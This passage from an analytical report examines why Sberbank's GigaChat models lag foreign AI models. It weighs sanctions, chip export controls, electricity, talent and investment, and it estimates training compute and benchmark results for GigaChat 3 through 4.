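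Sberbank and Yandex have faced the same export controls but different financial sanctions. The EU sanctioned Yandex's co-founder Arkady Volozh in 2022 and removed him from its list in March 2024, as The Moscow Times reported in *EU Lifts Sanctions on Yandex Co-Founder Volozh* (2024). Ukraine sanctioned Yandex in 2023, according to its anti-corruption agency, NACP. Britain sanctioned the subsidiary Yandex Bank in June 2026, as Codreanu reported in *The United Kingdom has imposed sanctions on Wildberries and Yandex*. In November, the EU sanctioned a co-owner, Alexander Chachava, according to CNews' *Европа ввела санкции против создательницы Wildberries и совладельца «Яндекса»* (2026) ("Europe Sanctions the Founder of Wildberries and a Co-Owner of Yandex"). The United States and the EU both froze Sberbank's assets, but neither appears to have frozen those of the main Yandex company.

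Krainov's complaint suggests that a Russian AI developer can run short of compute without being under blocking sanctions. This supports the view that the export controls did most of the damage and the sanctions on the bank added less. It doesn't show how much less, because neither Sber nor Yandex publishes its GPU count and Yandex began with more supercomputing power.

In October 2026, Yandex was moving its supercomputers to new sites after drone attacks, CNews reported, although the company said the machines were undamaged and would keep training models. The shortage has not stopped Yandex from building large models. A week before Krainov spoke, it presented an experimental one that uses 80 billion parameters for each piece of text.

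### China's chips and China's money

Gref overstated the contrast with China when he said, according to Kommersant, that Chinese companies were not limited in computing capacity. They too have faced American chip controls since 2022. They got round these partly with smuggled GPUs, and they also had Huawei's chips and slower chips that Nvidia made to comply with the rules.

China's lead over Russia thus shows export controls alone do not determine how far behind a country will be. Looser controls may explain part of that lead, but so may a domestic chip industry and much larger budgets. Solntsev said in October that AI investment in Russia was tens of times lower than in the United States and China. Sberbank planned to spend more than 450 billion roubles, or about $5 billion, on all its information technology from 2024 to 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia's Sberbank AI to make 60 per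 cent of corporate loan decisions* (2024). ByteDance's orders for one model of Huawei chip exceeded that amount.

On Selectel's figures, a GPU server costs about twice as much in Russia as in the United States, so an American company that spends twenty times as much as Sber can buy about forty times as many servers. If the controls disappeared and prices became equal, it could still buy twenty times as many. This rough calculation leaves out any effect of sanctions on Sber's budget. The Moscow Times (2023) argued that sanctions had cut Russian AI companies off from the kind of capital that fuelled American growth. Still, a lack of money could account for more of the compute gap than the price of evading the controls.

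Some of the restraint was Sber's choice. In 2025, Vedyakhin warned that "excessive investments in AI infrastructure" might not pay off, and said Russia was immune to an AI bubble because it had not overspent. A company that could buy GPUs freely might be less quick to say this, but the argument about returns would apply even without sanctions.

### Electricity and building sites

When Gref blamed a shortage of computing power in November 2024, he was referring largely to a shortage of sites for data centres. He said Sber had once thought a 40-megawatt data centre very big, but would no longer consider a site with less than 200 megawatts and preferred 300 to 400. Such sites were hard to find. Stanislav Bliznyuk, who headed the rival T-Bank, said it was very difficult to find room even for two 50-megawatt centres, and he also complained about electricity tariffs.

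A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, and cooling and other equipment might add a third. At that rate, 200 megawatts would support about 15,000 servers, or 120,000 GPUs, 15 times the number of H100s identified in the Indian shipments. Sber would have used some of the space for ordinary banking computers, and large sites take years to fill. But Gref is unlikely to have sought that much power if he expected the controls to keep GPUs out of Russia permanently.

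Vedyakhin estimated that Russia's power sector needed 40 trillion roubles ($506 billion) for generation and another 5 trillion for grids over 16 years to supply the whole country, not only AI. When Sber's leaders mention a shortage of "compute," they can therefore mean a lack of generating capacity as well as a lack of chips that the US government will not license.

### Talent, institutions and a late start

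Kiselev, an economist writing for the Carnegie Endowment, focuses on problems other than compute. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026), he points out that Russian research spending has barely changed as a share of GDP since 2010 and that the country scores badly in an international ranking of talent. He thinks weak institutions are the deeper problem, because entrepreneurs without secure property rights or independent courts have little reason to build companies that powerful people could take from them. He regards GigaChat as a niche product, mainly for the Russian state sector.

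Kiselev's evidence that the economy had stagnated for a decade or more makes it unlikely that Russia's problems all began in 2022. But he also writes that the war, sanctions and the emigration of specialists widened the technological gap. One of his examples is Nebius, the Dutch-based company that Volozh set up, which won a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Nebius shows what Russian-trained engineers can do abroad, but it can also buy Nvidia's chips legally, so its success could reflect good institutions, access to hardware or both. China is also a problem for his argument that regimes where a small circle holds all the power are destined for technological stagnation, because he names DeepSeek beside ChatGPT as a model transforming the world economy.

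Gref's claim that Russia matches China in everything but compute is doubtful. In bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025), Maxim Malyshev, who runs the Russian agency Notamedia, attributed Russia's lag to a later start and less training data as well as a lack of computing power. The Moscow Times noted that Russia's AI strategy had concentrated on defence, manufacturing and agriculture, which have less use for generative AI than consumer businesses do.

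A manager who blames a shortage of compute deflects blame from his own staff and strategy, and strengthens the case for state help. Sber also benefits from calling the lag small, since it now markets "sovereign AI" to developing countries, as Bryanski and Fabrichnaya reported in *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*. The claim "six months behind, for lack of chips" serves both purposes. It may still be true, and Gref's admission that the lag will persist is unlikely to help Sber's marketing.

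But Solntsev's statement that GigaChat began a year behind points to another cause. When Sber released it in April 2023, both Christofari machines were still working and the export controls were only fourteen months old. The controls may have deprived Sber of a third supercomputer later that year, but they can explain little of the initial lag.

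## What the GigaChat models show about Sber's compute

Sber's models provide a rough check on its managers' complaints about a shortage of compute. Sber publishes the weights (the trained parameters) of its largest GigaChat models, so their sizes are public. A model's size and the amount of training text are enough to estimate how much computation its training required. For the latest models, the estimates exceed what the two Christofari supercomputers could plausibly have supplied.

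### Parameters, tokens and experts

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers measure training data in tokens. A tokenizer that splits the same text into fewer tokens saves compute. *GigaChat Family* (2025), the GigaChat team's paper on Sber's first open GigaChat models, reports that Sber's best tokenizer averaged 4.18 characters of Russian text per token, compared with 2.39 for DeepSeek-V2's. DeepSeek-V2 would need about 75 percent more tokens for the same Russian text.

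An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process each token. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires working backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The usual estimate for training is therefore six operations per parameter per token.

GigaChat 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Each of these layers uses eight of its 256 experts per token, plus one that is always on, according to Antipov's (2026) *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* ("Sber Has Released an AI Monster with 708 Billion Parameters. Anyone Can Have It"). Only about 41 billion of the model's 708 billion parameters are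 active for any one token, so it needs roughly as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 41 billion parameters.

The design does not save memory in the same way, because the next token may need any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, GigaChat 4 takes up 708 gigabytes. Sber suggests using two servers with eight H100s each, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total.

### From 13 billion parameters to 708 billion

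| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ruGPT-3.5, used for the first GigaChat | 2023 | 13 billion | 13 billion | about 0.9 trillion | 7 × 10²² |
| GigaChat-A3B | 2025 (paper) | 20 billion | 3.3 billion | about 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | November 2025 | 702 billion | 36 billion | 14 or 20 trillion | 3.0 or 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
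| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 2026 | 432 billion | 28 billion | probably about 11 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| GigaChat 4 | 26 November 2026 | 708 billion | 41 billion | about 20 trillion (target) | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |

The table leaves out the proprietary Lite, Pro and MAX models because *GigaChat Family* does not give their sizes. It also leaves out *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, a March 2026 update of GigaChat 3 with the same number of parameters.

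The token counts are less certain than the sizes. For GigaChat 3 Ultra, *GigaChat3-702B-A36B-preview*, from the GPU rental company immers.cloud, gives more than 20 trillion, while SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra* gives 14 trillion. Timing may explain some of the difference, since Mid-East.Info's *Europe's largest open-source release* reports that Sber released the preview while still training it. Antipov reports that Sber raised its target from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion for GigaChat 4. The lower figure is presumably for GigaChat 3.5, since he compares the two models throughout.

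The web text used to train GigaChat-A3B was 64 percent English and 26 percent Russian. Sber also trained the model on the same 230 billion tokens of computer code between five and six times. For GigaChat 3, Sber used about 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, which other models had generated. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training a model of the same size on it, and the table does not include the operations used to generate these tokens.

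### Too much for the Christofari machines

If GigaChat 3 Ultra was trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training took 6 × 36 billion × 20 trillion operations, or about 4.3 × 10²⁴. Christofari Neo's 792 A100s have a combined peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Because GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data, 40 percent of peak is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job. At that rate, Christofari Neo would have needed about 506 days for 20 trillion tokens or 354 days for 14 trillion. A cluster of 2,000 H100s would have needed 63 or 44 days, respectively.

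DeepSeek-V3 is a good check on this method because it has a similar design and DeepSeek published its GPU-hours. It has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 percent of peak performance, that would take 2.3 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million GPU-hours for pre-training, about 15 percent more. At DeepSeek's efficiency, Christofari Neo would have needed about 585 days for 20 trillion tokens, rather than the estimated 506.

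Sber had less time than that. Salute-developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, Sber's own description of the model, calls it "inspired by DeepSeek V3," although Sber trained it from scratch. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, and Sber released the preview 328 days later. Christofari Neo could have processed about 13 trillion tokens in that time if Sber had started at once and used the machine for nothing else.

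The later models make this much harder to believe. Training GigaChat 3, 3.5 and 4 took a total of between 9.8 and 11.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and Sber released the last of them 700 days after DeepSeek-V3. Christofari Neo would have needed at least 1,140 days to do this training. Adding the older Christofari, with its 1,200 V100s, would in theory cut that to about 710 days. But this would have left no time on either machine for customers, experiments or failed runs, and engineers would have had to make two generations of GPU work together efficiently.

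Sber therefore almost certainly had other hardware. The minimum needed to make up the difference was about 160 to 210 H100s running alongside Christofari Neo for all 700 days. Sber probably needed many more, because it could not start training GigaChat 4 until it had settled the design. Finishing that model in six months would take about 800 H100s, and finishing it in three months about 1,600. The larger number is a fifth of the H100s that trade records show going from India to Russia in 2024.

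### What Sber has disclosed about its GPUs

Sber has been more open about the hardware it used for its early models. According to its model card for ruGPT-3.5, training took about 45 days on 512 V100s, followed by about 20 days on 200 A100s. Those are the chips in the two Christofari machines, which have more than enough of them for both stages.

*GigaChat Family* mentions training on "over 256 GPUs" but not which kind. It estimates that training the base model emitted 251 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If Russian electricity produces about 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, that is about 630,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to run A100s and their cooling for roughly 580,000 GPU-hours. The six-operations formula gives about 440,000 A100-hours at 40 percent of peak. H100s would have needed about 140,000 hours and well under half the electricity. The figures therefore fit A100s better, but the paper does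 not give its emission factor, and an inefficient run on H100s could have used as much electricity.

Sber appears to have trained later models on newer chips. It trained GigaChat 3.5 Ultra "in native FP8 across all training stages," according to the model card. FP8 stores each number in one byte, half the size of the usual 16-bit formats. An H100 can calculate directly in FP8 at up to twice its 16-bit speed, but an A100 lacks the circuits to do so, so Sber would have had little reason to choose the format for Christofari Neo. Some AMD and Chinese chips also support FP8, so the model card alone does not show that Sber used Nvidia chips.

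Developers who submit models to MERA, a set of Russian-language tests for AI models, are asked which hardware they used. *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026), the GigaChat team's entry from March, lists 32 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia before it began shipping the H100, so these chips cannot have come from Sber's lawful pre-war purchases.

The entry describes the hardware used to run GigaChat 3, not to train it, which would have taken 32 H100s at least seven years. Sber could also have rented the chips from a foreign company, so the entry doesn't prove that it owned any. Developers do not always fill in the hardware field carefully. Another MERA entry for the same model lists a single A100, which could hold barely a tenth of the model and presumably only sent questions to a larger system. Still, 32 H100s is a plausible number for a model of this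 size, and the entry listing them is better evidence of what Sber uses than any of the trade records.

### Compared with the leaders

Training GigaChat 4 took about one and a half times as many operations as training DeepSeek-V3, which was also developed under American chip controls and came out 23 months earlier.

The gap with American companies is harder to measure because most of them keep their figures secret. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken under 10²⁶ operations to train. GigaChat 4 took about a twentieth of that limit, so most of those Claude models used less than about 20 times as much compute, and for some the gap may have been much smaller. If Frolov had Claude in mind when he claimed that Sber works 100 times more cheaply, some of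 the savings would have to come from outside the final training run.

These numbers also omit most of the experiments before a final run and much of the training after it.

### GigaChat 4's results

Sber tested GigaChat 4 against several open-weight models from other countries. Faisal (2026), in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*, and Antipov reported these scores, in percent:

| Test | GigaChat 4 | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V4.1 | GLM-5.3 | Mistral Large 4 |
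|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 80.89 | 64.70 | — | — | — |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | 71.26 | 30.30 | 61.80 | 71.67 | 77.78 |
| HLE (hard academic questions) | 23.91 | — | 43.42 | — | — |
| DeepSWE (long software projects) | 35.40 | — | 74.34 (Flash) | — | — |

On command-line tasks, GigaChat 4 beat DeepSeek and nearly matched GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Faisal considers its 80.89 on SWE-bench Verified a strong score for an open-weight model. But it scored less than half of what DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did on DeepSWE and was far behind on HLE. Faisal noted that Sber left the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, out of its comparison.

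How much GigaChat 4 improved on GigaChat 3.5 depends on which scores one uses for the older model. Sber's model card for the "instant" version of GigaChat 3.5, which answers without reasoning at length first, lists 42.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 13.48 on Terminal-Bench 2, well below the scores in the table. The higher scores may be for GigaChat 3.5's separate reasoning version, or Sber may have changed the software that lets the model use tools. GigaChat 4 can work in either mode, and scored 80.82 on SWE-bench Verified even in instant mode.

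Model size does not easily explain the DeepSWE result. V4 Flash, part of DeepSeek's smaller line, has 284 billion parameters, two-fifths as many as GigaChat 4. A more likely explanation is the training a model gets after it has learned from text. Developers teach models to carry out long tasks partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. Each attempt can take a lot of compute. In its model card, Sber calls one form of this, online reinforcement learning, the "headline addition" of GigaChat 3.5, so the company had little time to develop it before GigaChat 4. A shortage of GPUs or a late decision to start could have delayed this work.

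Sber also presented GigaChat 4 as catching up with the world's leading models. According to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026) ("Sberbank Presents GigaChat 4"), those models could already work with code, files and other tools for hours, and now a Russian one could too.

GigaChat 3.5 makes Sber look more efficient. Before any training as an assistant, it averaged 72.3 on general tests, against 71.5 for the corresponding version of DeepSeek V3.2, and was also ahead in mathematics and code. If Sber did train it on 11 trillion tokens, that took a little over half as many operations as training DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed V3.2. This supports Frolov's view that a follower can save compute, though by a factor of about two rather than 100. After training as assistants, the two models were nearly level, with DeepSeek scoring 61.0 and GigaChat 60.1 on a set of tests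 that included several in Russian. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, so the result is broadly consistent with the lag of about six months that Gref described.

MERA is closer to an outside ranking, although Alena Fenogenova, who was lead author on the paper that introduced it, also supervised research for *GigaChat Family*. In November 2025, Sber's developers described GigaChat 3 Ultra as first on MERA, with a score of 0.683. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra scored higher in March 2026, at 0.712, but ranks 22nd. Even on tests in Russian, where Sber should have an advantage, other developers seem to have improved faster.

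### Saturation or scarcity

Vedyakhin, Gref's first deputy, said in mid-2026 that parameter counts had reached saturation. That view, like Oreshkin's doubts about making models bigger, is convenient for anyone short of GPUs. GigaChat 3.5 had 40 percent fewer parameters than its predecessor, and IT Brief UK reported that the new model used fewer computing resources.

The mixture-of-experts design is not in itself a sign of scarce compute. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google, which had plenty of chips, showed in 2017 that it could work in large language models. The French company Mistral, which can buy from Nvidia legally, used it for Mixtral, a model with 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. The design gives any developer a better model for the same amount of computation. In Sber's own experiments, GigaChat-A3B trained twice as fast as a dense model with 8 billion parameters.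 The share of parameters that are active in Sber's largest models rose from 5.1 percent in GigaChat 3 to 6.5 percent in GigaChat 3.5, then fell to 5.8 percent in GigaChat 4, so Sber has not been making these models steadily sparser to save compute.

GigaChat 3.5 looks like an attempt to save hardware at inference. In FP8, its 432 billion parameters fit on one server with eight H100s, while GigaChat 3's 702 billion need two. It also stores about a quarter as much data for each token of a conversation, so a server can handle longer texts or more users. Halving the number of servers needed for each copy of the model saves a lot of money when an AI server costs twice as much in Russia as in the United States. But Sber also wants other companies to run GigaChat on their own machines, and those companies would prefer a smaller model even without sanctions.

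GigaChat 4 went back up to 708 billion parameters and two servers. By the estimates above, its training took about 2.7 times as many operations as GigaChat 3.5's. Sber would have had trouble training it at all if the company's supply of compute had been shrinking. Vedyakhin may well be right that adding parameters was no longer the best use of Sber's GPUs. GigaChat 4 has less than one percent more parameters than GigaChat 3 had a year earlier, and much of the extra compute went into training on more text.
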